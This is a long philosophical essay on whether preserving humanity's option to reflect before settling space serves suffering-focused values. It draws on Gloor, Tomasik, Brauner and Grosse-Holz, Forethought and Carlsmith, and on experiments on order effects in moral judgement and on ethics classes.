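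The argument applies the economists' concept of quasi-option value to the human species. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argued that people who are deeply unsure what is valuable should preserve, and ideally improve, their ability to find out and to steer the future accordingly. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, argued that if humanity continues to exist, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct in the future", or, more realistically, of having a much smaller population. *The expected value of the long term future* applies the same reasoning to the view that existence itself is a harm. If that view is right, "sufficiently unbiased descendants" could probably act on it.

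This argument is powerful under the right assumptions. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that settling space would be terrible, worth −100, and gives a 10 per cent chance to its being wonderful, worth +100. Extinction counts as zero, which leaves out the deaths of everyone alive, a catastrophe on almost any moral view. If humanity survives and settles space in either case, the expected value is 10 − 90 = −80. If later generations discover the truth and settle space only if doing so would be wonderful, the expected value is 10. The chance to decide later therefore makes survival better than extinction, even for someone nearly sure that settlement would be terrible.

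But that person also has to trust later generations a great deal. Let c be the chance that they discover the truth and act on it, and suppose that otherwise they settle space. Survival is then worth 10c − 80(1 − c), which is positive only if c is above 89 per cent. Someone who thinks settlement has a 20 per cent chance of being wonderful needs c above 75 per cent, and for someone evenly divided, any c above zero is enough.

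### Why the option is missing where it matters

This calculation treats c as independent of how bad the future is. Gloor disputed that assumption in a 2018 essay, in passages that Oswald-Drummond (2023) collected in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*. The argument assumes a future run by thoughtful altruists who are modest enough to change course. Gloor replied that if such people are in charge, they will already have prevented most bad futures. Someone who works only on survival and leaves moral philosophy to later generations therefore protects suffering-focused concerns "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed". Gloor expects most future suffering to come from cases in which events become irreversible before anyone has thought the matter through, and doubts that long, careful reflection is even the most likely outcome.

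Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, agree with Gloor about this argument, although they think preventing extinction is good on most moral views. They say later people would stay out of space for moral reasons only if they surpassed us in their values or in their grasp of what settlement would be like, resisted strong economic incentives to leave, and stopped every group from leaving. A society that made great progress but fell just short would settle space anyway, so its progress would add nothing to the value of this option.

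A worked example with invented numbers assigns equal probabilities to a suffering-focused view and a "balanced" view that also values creating good things. It does the same for control by indifferent people and control by good people.

| | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused view is right | −100 | −10 if they settle, 0 if they decline |
| Balanced view is right | −5 | +100 |

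If everyone settles space, the average of the four cases is −3.75. If good people decline to settle whenever the suffering-focused view is right, the average rises to −1.25. The −100 remains because indifferent people have no wish to decline. In a separate model, where the future's value probably lies between −0.9 and +0.9, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the value of being able to decline at 0.07.

In *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a 2019 master's thesis, Rozendal doubted that later people could use the option that survival preserves. People usually value an option when they don't know whether they will need it, can't get it back once it is lost and will be able to use it later. The first two conditions hold, because nobody knows whether human civilisation will make the universe better and nobody can reverse extinction. The third may fail, because a divided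 society might be unable to change course even if it wanted to, and a united but callous society wouldn't want to. Only a society that is both able and willing to change course has the option, and its future would probably be good anyway.

In a larger example, there are 100 equally likely futures. In 60 of them, careful people are in control, and settling space would cause 1 unit of suffering. In the other 40, nobody careful is in control, and settlement causes 100 units. Total suffering is 60 + 4,000 = 4,060 units. If every careful society reflected and decided not to settle, it would avert 60 units, about 1.5 per cent of the total. Putting careful people in control of just one of the other 40 futures would avert 99 units.

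The result depends heavily on how much worse the uncontrolled futures are. If they contained only twice as much suffering as the careful ones, reflection could avert 60 units out of 140, or 43 per cent. The option would also be worth far more if some societies could recover. If one in ten of the uncontrolled futures came under careful control in time to prevent all their suffering, that would avert another 400 units and bring the total averted to 11 per cent. Dictatorships on Earth have often collapsed or reformed, so this isn't absurd. Evidence that people can escape from bad futures would therefore help the option-value argument more than evidence that they would behave wisely in good ones.

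Anthony DiGiovanni, an s-risk researcher whose beginner's guide to the subject Oswald-Drummond quotes, is doubtful about such escapes. He thinks futures with s-risks tend to be ones in which ordinary human values no longer guide what happens. This could come about if AI systems permanently disempower people, or if people settle space before they have reflected together. Wanting to keep humanity's options open is therefore as much a reason to prevent those futures as to prevent extinction.

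If people in a dystopia could reflect and agree to stop, Oswald-Drummond asks, "why would these worlds be so dystopian?" Oswald-Drummond concludes that some effort should go into making the future better if humanity survives, not that anyone should consider making extinction more likely.

One reader complained that the post's title would lead people to remember it as an attack on keeping options open in general. The critics object to survival without any assurance of wisdom, but the long reflection is a plan for acquiring wisdom. Bostrom also hoped that humanity would do more than survive, gaining insight and coordination along with technology without corrupting its values. If a pause put careful people in control of ten of the 40 uncontrolled futures, it would avert 990 units, nearly a quarter of the total. This is consistent with the critics' arithmetic, but someone has to show that a pause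 would have this effect.

### Whose choice it would be

Even a careful society might choose something that a suffering-focused person would consider monstrous. In a comment on Oswald-Drummond's post, Tomasik argued that keeping options open works best when the same person will make the later choice, and even then people can lose their ideals or become selfish. He added that "humanity as a whole is a very different agent from myself", and he expects it often to choose the exact opposite of what he would. After long thought, people might knowingly accept enormous suffering for the sake of even more happiness. They might also endorse harsh retribution, punish outsiders and heretics severely, or value free will above preventing harm.

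Tomasik compares humanity to machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips. Even if the machines first held a long reflection on whether to make the paperclips green or blue, or to make staples instead, this would not reassure anyone who dislikes the whole project.

The example of 100 futures above leaves out this worry because it assumes that careful people cause little suffering. Suppose that in 20 of the 60 careful futures, people deliberately accept 50 units of suffering in exchange for a great deal of happiness. The total rises to 5,040 units, of which the other 40 careful societies can avert at most 40, or 0.8 per cent. A society that held the total view could use its option exactly as intended and, after reflection, choose Vinding's imagined population of 10³² people, nearly all of them extremely happy and 10²⁴ of them in torment.

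Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more hopeful. They think later people's concerns will probably either overlap with what we would want after ideal reflection or involve things we regard as neutral. They consider it much less likely that later people would value exactly what we abhor. A machine that maximises paperclips, for example, has no particular aversion to flourishing life. They also argue that partial agreement can be enough. If you care about only one thing and your successors care about that and two other things, they may still produce more of it than you could, because they know so much more.

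Pursuing several aims at once works well when they compete only for resources, as when a foundation divides its budget between malaria and literacy, but less well when pursuing one aim damages another. If later people cared equally about reducing suffering, creating happy lives and spreading nature to other planets, the second and third aims could produce suffering faster than the first removed it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that harmful side effects could outweigh the intended benefits, as they think has happened with factory farming, and that their optimism is less relevant to people whose values would remain unusual after reflection.

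One could also argue that Tomasik should become less sure of his views if most wise and well-informed people ended up disagreeing with him. This is reasonable if reflection tends to find moral truth, but if it mainly develops the values people start with, their disagreement shows only that most of them started with values different from his.

Vinding's comment on the same post makes the simpler point that keeping options open also keeps open the option of losing control and bringing about a worst-case future. *The option value of civilization* similarly compares humanity to an investor who has bought a call option and sold a put option. The call pays off if prices rise, and the put loses money if they fall. An investor who holds only the call can welcome uncertainty, since the most they can lose is what they paid for it. The more likely an evil future is, the larger the put and the less reason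 to welcome uncertainty. The essay treats such a future as far less likely than the simple loss of everything valuable. But for someone with a suffering-focused view, the put is nearly the whole investment, so even a small chance of an evil future matters a great deal.

### What remains of the argument

Gloor accepts part of the option-value argument. Some risk of terrible suffering would remain even if careful people were in charge, so later generations would still have something to prevent. They would also know more, and discoveries about how to compare infinite amounts of value, or about what people can infer from their own existence, might change their view of what matters. They might learn, for instance, that the suffering humanity could relieve elsewhere matters more than the suffering it would cause by expanding.

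Gloor also considers people who can't decide whether creating happy lives is as important as preventing misery. If many people came to believe it is after long reflection, their agreement might be a sign that the future would go better by that standard than now seems likely. Gloor thinks these points make option value highly relevant for someone who gives substantial credence to views that prize a large and happy future, but don't make survival the top priority for someone who gives those views a credence of only a few per cent.

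Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that the value of leaving the choice to later generations depends on why a person is unsure. Two people may be equally unsure whether settling space would be good. If one of them trusts later generations to be kind but can't decide between moral views, letting those generations choose is very valuable to that person. The other has settled moral views but doubts that later generations will care about morality, and so gains nothing from leaving the choice to them. Many suffering-focused people are in the second position.

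Survival may have other advantages for people who want only to minimise suffering. If humanity died out, another species might evolve on Earth and settle space, or visitors might arrive from elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such settlers to share fewer of our values. Suppose that, after human extinction, others would have a one-in-four chance of settling the region people would have settled. Human settlement would then lead to less expected suffering if the others would cause more than four times as much suffering as people would. Nobody has good evidence about that ratio, since humanity is the only known technological species.

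The universe may also contain suffering already. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess there is a 20 per cent chance that we would, on reflection, find the universe full of beings we care about, in which case people would devote a quarter of their altruistic effort to relieving those beings' suffering. If people put 40 times as much effort into altruism as into deliberate harm, they would relieve about twice as much suffering as they created. They call these wild guesses and the result an upper bound. If the ratio were below 20 to 1, people would create more suffering than they relieved. The estimate also counts only suffering that people inflict on purpose, while many of the s-risks that worry researchers are side effects of pursuing something else.

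### A pause compared with leaving now

A plan to reflect first should be compared with humanity surviving and settling space immediately, rather than with extinction, the alternative considered so far. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches s-risks, puts the chance that space settlement would cause more suffering than it reduces at about 70 per cent, even with people in control. Someone who accepts that estimate and cares mainly about suffering has a reason to prefer waiting.

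Waiting by itself would prevent little of the suffering, though. A 10,000-year pause would shorten a billion-year settlement by one part in 100,000. If Vinding's 10²⁴ tormented lives were spread evenly over the billion years, the pause would prevent 10¹⁹ of them. That is thousands of times the number of farmed animals that might die during the pause, but 99.999 per cent of the tormented lives would remain. For people with suffering-focused views, the main benefit has to come from changing what happens after the pause.

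Distance is the best reason to think that a pause could do this. DiGiovanni argues that if people settle space before reflecting together, the distances between their civilisations could severely reduce their ability to cooperate against s-risks or on any other moral priority. Suppose a colony 1,000 light years from Earth starts creating minds that suffer. People on Earth can't learn of it for 1,000 years, and any help they send takes at least another 1,000 to arrive. By then the colony may have founded colonies of its own. If people reach a moral conclusion before anyone leaves, they can write it into the first expedition's plans, whereas afterwards they can only broadcast it and hope that the colonists agree.

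A pause also allows for choices less drastic than staying on Earth forever. Brauner and Grosse-Holz define option value narrowly, as the value of later people deciding not to settle space, and that decision requires an exceptionally altruistic and united society. Settling space in a way that limits suffering requires much less altruism and unity. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that most of the suffering of minds people might create as tools, such as sentient robots, could be avoided with little loss of productivity. If they are right, even a little concern for these minds would prevent much of their suffering. Someone who holds the total view would also prefer a happy galaxy without a tormented minority, so suffering-focused people could bargain for safeguards that require little sacrifice from others, and they would be in a much better position to do so before space settlement began.

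In the example of the 100 futures, a pause that put careful people in control of one more future would avert 99 units, more than all the careful societies together could avert by declining to settle. But if a pause required the kind of world government that Hanson expects, and cruel people captured it, one careful future would become an uncontrolled one. That loss would outweigh everything the careful societies could achieve by declining to settle. Suffering-focused people therefore have more reason than most to care about who would enforce a pause and how.

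On balance, people who prioritise reducing suffering gain more from a lasting pause than from immediate expansion into space. The pause keeps the worst suffering within reach of people who might stop it, and gives time to agree on safeguards. Any suffering on Earth that the pause prolongs reduces this gain. Those who share Tomasik's distrust of humanity gain least, because they expect the reflection to end in a confident decision to expand. Even so, they would probably be better served by a planned expansion with some protection for its victims than by a careless, immediate one.

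A pause on settling space that only some groups keep might be worse for suffering-focused people than no pause. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that, without a single world authority, people who wanted to stay out of space would have to stop every group from leaving. The groups most likely to break an agreement to wait are those that care least about other people's moral concerns. If 99 careful groups waited 10,000 years and one careless group left in the first century, the careless group would have a head start of at least 9,900 years in settling the galaxy, which it would not have had if everyone had left together.

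## Gloor's account of reflecting in a world without emergencies

People who prioritise reducing suffering gain most from a pause if those who reflect during it end up taking suffering seriously, which may depend on the conditions in which they reflect. In *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor argues that someone has to choose these conditions in advance, and that the choice can change what people end up valuing. Gloor writes mainly about one person in an ideal setting, but a society that paused for centuries would face similar choices.

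### Setting up the reflection

Idealised values are the values a person or group would hold after reflecting under conditions they endorse. Gloor makes this concrete by imagining a comfortable retreat, such as a mansion beside a forest lake, where a superintelligent adviser can run experiments in virtual reality. In these experiments, a copy of the person's younger self might discover moral philosophy through different books, or grow up with a different sex or social class. The copies report what they have learned, and the person eventually gives the adviser a precise statement of what they value.

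The person first has to decide whether to have company. Years alone could make them lonely and bored, which might affect their conclusions. Friends and relatives would bring their own values, and people tend to sympathise with the values of those they love. For a whole society, who takes part is a political question.

The order in which people encounter arguments may also matter. Gloor suggests that people may grow more attached to a principle each time they reconcile it with their other beliefs. Suppose someone reads a powerful case for creating as much happiness as possible, builds a consistent view around it, and only then reads about torture. They have more to give up than someone who read about torture first. Gloor notes that ethical views within effective altruism already cluster by place and reflect what people read first.

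The person could also choose to reason better or to feel new emotions, but would have to ask whether they trust the judgement of the person they would become. Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that people would give up all their other values to eat more of it. This change in values might feel to them like being convinced by a moral argument. Gloor thinks people could avoid such traps in theory but might struggle to do so in practice.

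People who make these choices already rely on their own judgement, so Gloor asks why they shouldn't form other moral convictions just as early. A person may be more confident that torture is terrible than that they know how to design a series of virtual-reality experiments. Gloor accepts that some people have good reason to settle certain views beforehand, because those views feel too important to risk unwanted drift. But Gloor recommends more reflection for people who don't yet understand the main options, and advises almost everyone against either extreme.

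One reader objected that it seems unsafe to form moral convictions while so much about consciousness remains confusing. Gloor replied that a conviction can simply be a view that someone is very confident they will keep, and needn't involve refusing to listen. Individuals can decide for themselves whether they are ready to form convictions, whereas a long reflection would make everyone act as cautiously as the reader who is still confused.

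### When nothing is urgent

The writer Nate Soares has argued that wanting to change the world takes a kind of desperation. People who feel it would gladly devote their lives to the world's hundredth-biggest problem, but can't, because 99 bigger ones come first. Gloor thinks this feeling helps explain why some people build their identity around helping others.

In the retreat Gloor imagines, the outside world is paused, so nobody needs rescuing from poverty and there are no factory farms to close. The person's own illnesses and hardships are gone too. Thinking about ethics there might feel less like a mission and more like finally writing a long-planned novel. The stakes would still be high, since the conclusions would determine what the person worked for afterwards. But Gloor expects people there to see themselves as protecting plans for a future utopia more often than as fighting present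 injustice.

Gloor calls this effect neither good nor bad in itself. A nurse in a field hospital knows things about pain that a philosopher beside a lake may never learn, but she may be too busy with her patients to think about anybody else. People who campaign during an emergency also need allies and have to defend their cause against rivals, which can make it harder to admit doubts. Calmer people might notice victims nobody campaigns for.

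The effect would probably still differ between moral views. Animal advocates and people with suffering-focused views often appeal to emergencies, so they would probably attract fewer committed followers. People who hold the total view would lose less, because everyone would be thinking about the size and quality of the future.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* describes an experiment that gives some support to this. A sample of 855 Americans compared a world without a catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills most people and one in which it kills everyone. Among those who ranked the outcomes in that order, only 19 per cent thought extinction was uniquely bad, meaning that more is lost between most people dying and everyone dying than between no catastrophe and most people dying. The share was 39 per cent when participants were reminded to consider the long-term consequences, and 67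 per cent when they were told that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long and much better future. Being told about a better future gave people a new reason to fear extinction, whereas the reminder only directed their attention to the long term. People in a long reflection would be thinking about the long term constantly, because their task would be to plan the distant future.

Unlike Gloor's retreat, a real pause wouldn't stop the rest of the world. Emergencies would disappear only if society dealt with them, as MacAskill suggests it might before the reflection begins. If society closed the factory farms first, later generations would know them only from films and books. So suffering-focused people might lose the argument about what to do with the galaxies because they had won their most urgent demand. They should still want the farms closed, since it would be grotesque to keep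 animals in agony just to teach people about suffering. But they would have good reason to insist that society preserve testimony and footage from the farms.

### Which experiences to include

Tomasik believes that emotions and life events shape moral views more than arguments do. He says many people adopted a suffering-focused view after a trauma such as depression or a painful illness, and that some gave it up once their depression lifted. He thinks the severe inflammation of the oesophagus he had as a teenager plausibly contributed to his own view. He offers no figures, so it is hard to know how common such histories are. If he is right, the result of reflection would depend on which experiences it included, and he sees no obvious point on which the results would converge.

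A common objection, which Tomasik traces to the researcher Carl Shulman, is that humans' worst pains are stronger than their best pleasures. Evolution probably made them so because an animal loses far more potential offspring through a deadly injury than it gains from one sexual encounter. Future minds could feel pleasures as intense as the pain of torture, and the objection holds that Tomasik would be less preoccupied with suffering if he had felt both.

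Tomasik agrees that he might well be, but doubts that this would be a discovery. Intense pleasure involves a strong desire for the experience to continue, and some of that desire might remain afterwards. He thinks that rewiring someone to feel extreme patriotism would likewise leave them more patriotic. This is a good reply, but it applies equally to his illness, which may have changed his motives without teaching him anything about value. Tomasik accepts this, and describes moral views as biases that people choose to keep.

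Gloor also considers a proposal to make thousands of copies of a person, give them different experiences and let them negotiate. He thinks this would be safer than altering one mind. But if most of the copies had felt extreme happiness, they would probably say that this happiness was enormously important, and the others might conclude that the majority had been corrupted.

A programme of new experiences would tend to favour happiness unless its organisers were willing to hurt people. Balancing the bliss with an equal dose of agony would require someone to undergo the agony, and people who think that preventing extreme suffering comes first can hardly ask for that. Tomasik says he would refuse an hour of it even in return for a million years of bliss. The organisers could instead listen to people who have already suffered terribly, as Dax Cowart did, but hearing about pain is much weaker than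 feeling it.

### Reflection without competition or growth

Larks worries about a different missing pressure. A tribe with too many false beliefs would fail at hunting, and a firm that misunderstood its customers would lose money. Larks argues that war and commerce have rewarded people who understand the world, and that the habits of thought they encourage also help in ethics. In a society with little war, limits on population and no space settlement, more ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or make believers look good. Larks thinks this already happens more in universities, where careers depend on colleagues' opinions, than in businesses, which have to make a profit.

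An end to economic growth could make matters worse. If one person could gain only at another's expense, people would put more effort into claiming a larger share, and moral arguments would help them do it. Larks expects such arguments to be propaganda, written to support a conclusion chosen in advance.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill proposes letting people move fairly freely between societies as a check on this. If many people leave one society for another, that is some evidence that the second is better. Larks replies that a country might be pleasant only because it lives off its neighbours. MacAskill also suggests that international rules might have to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Larks points out that such a rule could keep people out of the places they most wanted to live.

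Larks is right that people reason better when mistakes have consequences. But a firm can succeed in a market by understanding its customers, even if it treats its victims badly. A farm that keeps hens in crowded cages can drive a kinder farm out of business. Gloor, drawing on the writer Wei Dai, says that without competition, reflection might be purer and more careful, or people might adopt extreme values that they could never live by in ordinary life. Larks also admits that the long reflection might not forbid growth, and a pause that banned only space settlement would leave most commerce and science unchanged. Larks would prefer people to reflect while they continue to grow and expand.

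Wei Dai also worries that moral change often comes from unstable contests to display virtue, in which people hide their real opinions, and that no country seems immune. A thriving economy would not remove this worry. Dai's father lived through China's Cultural Revolution, in which young Red Guards publicly shamed their elders, and used to warn that it could happen again. Dai once hoped that a stable world government could give humanity centuries to work out its values.

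In an online exchange, another participant answered that such episodes pass, while longer trends, such as the rejection of slavery and racism, continue. Wei Dai replied that a society in a moral panic might abandon the pause before the panic passed and lock in its values by building them into a superintelligent AI. The Cultural Revolution ended after people grew exhausted and Mao died, but Wei Dai fears that AI could keep a similar movement going in the future.

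As with the risk of extinction, even a small yearly chance of such a panic would add up over a long reflection. Nobody can predict which values would win, but those that are easy to display and dangerous to question would have an advantage. People with unusual views, including many who focus on suffering, would therefore have the most to fear.

### Order and framing among philosophers

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether trained philosophers resist influences such as the order of the arguments. Their participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

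Participants imagined a runaway boxcar about to kill five people. In one case, flipping a switch would send it down a sidetrack, where it would kill one person instead. In another, the only way to stop it was to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. The share of participants who gave the two acts the same moral rating was 24 per cent when the switch came first and 45 per cent when the push came first.

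Philosophers' judgements were no more stable than anyone else's. Among 99 professors who specialised in ethics, some of whom saw a version with a trapdoor instead of a push, 26 per cent rated the two cases equally when the switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. The order would have changed the result of a majority vote among them, although the group is too small for the exact figures to be reliable.

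The wording of a choice had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a safe plan and a risky one for dealing with a disaster. Among the philosophers, 79 per cent preferred the risky plan when the description gave the number who would die, compared with 32 per cent when it gave the number who would be saved, though the odds were the same.

Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question, and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the others over the boxcar cases, but the order of the cases influenced them just as much. Being familiar with the cases or having a stable opinion about them did not reduce the effect either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found this surprising, and are still inclined to think that people with enough expertise would resist such influences.

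It is less clear whether order also affects general principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that 62 per cent of philosophers agreed that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect when they saw the cases in one order, but only 46 per cent agreed when they saw them in another. That difference disappeared in the 2015 experiment. The effect on judgements about particular cases is better established, and later research has confirmed it, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021). Schwitzgebel (2015) suggests that such judgements may not be stable enough to support philosophical theories. A long reflection that relied on thought experiments would have to deal with this problem.

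### An ethics class and what students bought

Boxcar cases test only people's opinions, whereas Gloor is concerned with commitment. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied both opinion and commitment in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* They divided 1,332 students in California into two groups. One group read an article against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a film that included footage from factory farms. The other did the same with material on giving to charity.

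Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. Receipts from campus restaurants showed that the share of the meat group's larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while the charity group's share stayed at 52. Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable change in purchases. But students' opinions predicted their purchases only weakly, which suggests that people can be persuaded of a view without being committed to it.

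The charity lesson may even have pushed students away from the view it argued for. They had read an essay by Singer against spending money on luxuries, yet they were slightly less inclined than the meat group to avoid such spending.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the lesson on meat but showed the film to only half of the classes. Opinions changed about as much in both halves. Among students who saw the film, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51 to 37 per cent. Among those who didn't, it fell from 50 to 47 per cent, which could easily be chance. The decline in their meat purchases was somewhat clearer when purchases of all sizes were counted.

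They had receipts for only 113 of the students they taught, so this is weak evidence about the film, but it fits Gloor's suggestion. An argument was enough to change what students thought, but seeing animals that are suffering now may have done more to change what they ate for lunch. If the farms had closed centuries earlier, the same film would show suffering that was long past, and might move people less.

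The people around the students also influenced their responses. In the first experiment, agreement that factory-farmed meat was unethical ranged from 27 per cent among one teaching assistant's students to 59 per cent among another's. In the second, students could anonymously pledge to avoid meat for a day, and the share who did so ranged from 5 to 79 per cent across classes. One student stood up and announced their decision to pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

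### Whether reflection makes people more utilitarian

If reflection reliably made people more utilitarian, a long pause would favour utilitarians however fair its rules were. Patil et al. (2021) describe a well-known theory that predicts this shift in people's views. It holds that quick emotional reactions lead people to follow moral rules, such as the rule against killing, while slower reasoning leads them to weigh consequences.

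*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012) seemed to confirm the theory. Participants who were first given maths problems with tempting wrong answers, meant to put them in a reflective mood, gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. But the paper's entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists two failed attempts to repeat the work.

Other experiments also give the theory little support. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* compared 543 people who answered under time pressure with 559 who had to wait before answering. The first group gave utilitarian answers 48.6 per cent of the time and the second 45.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In the 2015 boxcar experiment, reflection made people judge killing one person to save five somewhat more harshly when it involved a push or a trapdoor. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity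 in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral rules but no more sensitive to consequences.

The kind of thinking people do may affect their moral views more than the amount. Byrd and Conway, in *Not all who ponder count costs*, found that people who reflected well on arithmetic problems leaned towards utilitarian answers, while those who reflected well on logic problems leaned towards both utilitarian answers and following rules. These are correlations, so they don't show that teaching more arithmetic would produce more utilitarians. But they suggest that a society preparing its citizens to reflect should be careful about which reasoning skills it teaches.

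None of this shows whether reflection favours the total view over suffering-focused views. Someone who wants to maximise happiness and someone who wants only to minimise suffering could both decide to sacrifice one person to save five. They disagree about whether to fill empty galaxies with happy people, and boxcar dilemmas don't involve that choice.

### From fifteen seconds to several centuries

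These experiments lasted between a few minutes and a few months, and most participants answered each question once, without knowing that others had seen a different version. People with centuries to think could read the same arguments in every order and notice when their answers changed. They could also present the arguments to different groups in different orders. These comparisons would show how much the answers depended on the order, but not which order was best.

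Experimental effects may also fade. Schwitzgebel and colleagues mention a study by Jalil and colleagues (2020), in which students ate less meat after a lesson on its effects on health and the climate. By the end of the academic year, they were eating about as much as before. A permanent programme of moral discussion might prevent this relapse, or people might grow bored with it.

Small effects that don't fade could be more important. Suppose the conditions of a reflection led 1 per cent of a view's remaining supporters to abandon it in each generation, and nobody joined. The view would still have 89 per cent of its supporters after 300 years, or about 12 generations, but less than 2 per cent after 10,000 years. An experiment with 1,100 people, such as the one on time pressure, could easily miss a shift of 1 per cent. So the lack of a clear effect in such experiments is only mildly reassuring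 about a reflection lasting centuries, and hardly reassuring about one lasting millennia.

A society could guard against this by having several groups reflect separately, some living close to severe suffering and others in places as calm as Gloor's retreat. If the groups reached similar conclusions, the choice of conditions would matter much less. Otherwise, people would have to choose between the conclusions, and their choice would depend on whether they thought calm or desperation distorted moral judgement.

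## What reflection plans assume about moral truth

If groups that reflected separately reached the same moral conclusions, many people would take the agreement as a sign that the conclusions were true. This inference makes most sense to moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. Moral anti-realists think there are no such truths, so they would conclude only that people's values develop in similar ways.

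Ord tries not to assume either that there is a moral truth or that there isn't. His plan aims for the moral truth if it exists, and otherwise for convergence or a compromise. But this leaves out the possibility that there is a moral truth and reflection doesn't reach it. People who converged on a mistake would be as sure of it as if it were true, so they wouldn't look for anything better.

### Why people who reflect might still disagree

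Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, argues that even under reasonably good conditions for reflection, it is unlikely that most people with power would converge on the right view of what makes a future good and want to act on it. The essay assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value available, so people would have to agree in great detail.

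The kind of convergence Forethought is looking for requires people who would change course if they learned that something else would do more good. That motivation is also unusual. Alice, for example, may help the poor or fight racism without ever asking whether she could do more good another way, and she might carry on as before if she found out that she could.

People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will have to decide what to use them for. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same place are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they walk, but after 100 miles even a small difference in direction leaves them far apart.

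Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the American government put intense pressure on it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If a pause needed the powerful world government that Hanson expects, people living under it would face similar pressure, and their agreement would be poor evidence of moral truth.

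People with modern values will naturally think that history has moved in the right direction, so the spread of liberal values over the past few centuries is less encouraging than it might seem. Forethought suggests that modern values might have been less individualistic if the industrial revolution had happened in China, and that liberal values may have spread because they suit industrial economies. The record also looks worse on some moral views. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people, so on the total view the move to smaller families may have been an enormous loss.

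Past moral progress often depended on mistreated people organising and protesting. Chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do this, even though whether to create those people is one of the main questions a long reflection would have to answer.

### If there is a moral truth

Forethought thinks convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, because people with different starting points might all arrive at the truth. But most people would probably find the truth very strange, and they might not want to act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people may prefer not to find out what they ought to do, as some already avoid lectures about giving to charity. If it doesn't, they may learn the truth and ignore it, as some people agree that they should give more to charity but don't do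 so.

Better advice wouldn't necessarily help, because people may not act on the moral views they would reach after reflection. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would no longer think your partner's interests deserved special weight. Most people would still buy the present. Forethought expects many people to see their idealised selves as alien creatures whose opinions they needn't follow.

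MacAskill would take a failure to converge as a reason to doubt that there is a moral truth, but the result is informative only for people who expect reflection to be able to find that truth if it exists. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that there is a moral truth, and puts the chance of convergence at 60 per cent if there is one and 20 per cent if there isn't. A failure to converge should lower their confidence in a moral truth to 33 per cent, and success should raise it to 75. If Forethought's arguments persuade them to lower the 60 per cent to 25, failure reduces their confidence only to 48 per cent and success raises it only to 56.

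Many religious people don't expect reflection to lead to moral agreement. A Christian who believes that sin clouds human judgement would predict disagreement even among brilliant people with a million years to think, and wouldn't count it as evidence against a moral truth.

### If there is none

On the simplest anti-realist view, the better outcome for you is just the one you prefer. People's preferences differ, so a society can't converge on an outcome that everyone prefers. A more promising version appeals to idealised values, so convergence depends on whether different people's idealised values would match.

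Forethought thinks that people who reflect probably wouldn't reach the same moral views if there is no moral truth. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of mind produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best, including experiences nobody has ever had. If there is no truth about these things, it is hard to see why they would settle on the same answers. *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* is more optimistic and predicts that factual discoveries will remove almost all moral disagreement. For example, it suggests there are facts about how to weigh different people's experiences against one another. Such facts would help utilitarians a great deal, but they would be less useful to people who don't think morality is mainly about adding up experiences.

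Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, asks whether even one person has a single set of idealised values. The idea of idealised values is attractive because it explains how people can be wrong about what they want. For example, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but he doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot made by aliens. If he knew, he would no longer care about it in the same way.

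Alfred only needs to learn a fact, but other cases are harder. Suppose a novel turns most of its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist has to decide whether reading it would be an education or a kind of brainwashing, and more facts won't settle that. Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, which probably aren't conscious, and insists that a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. The ordinary Carlsmith can't tell whether this version of himself has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

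Somebody therefore has to choose which kind of reflection counts as ideal. People could rely on their present preferences about how to reflect, but these may conflict or be mistaken. They could instead ask which method they would choose after ideal reflection, but that is circular, and a successfully brainwashed person would approve of the brainwashing. Extra checks, such as having ten copies of you think for a thousand years, don't solve the problem either, because you can always ask why there aren't a hundred copies.

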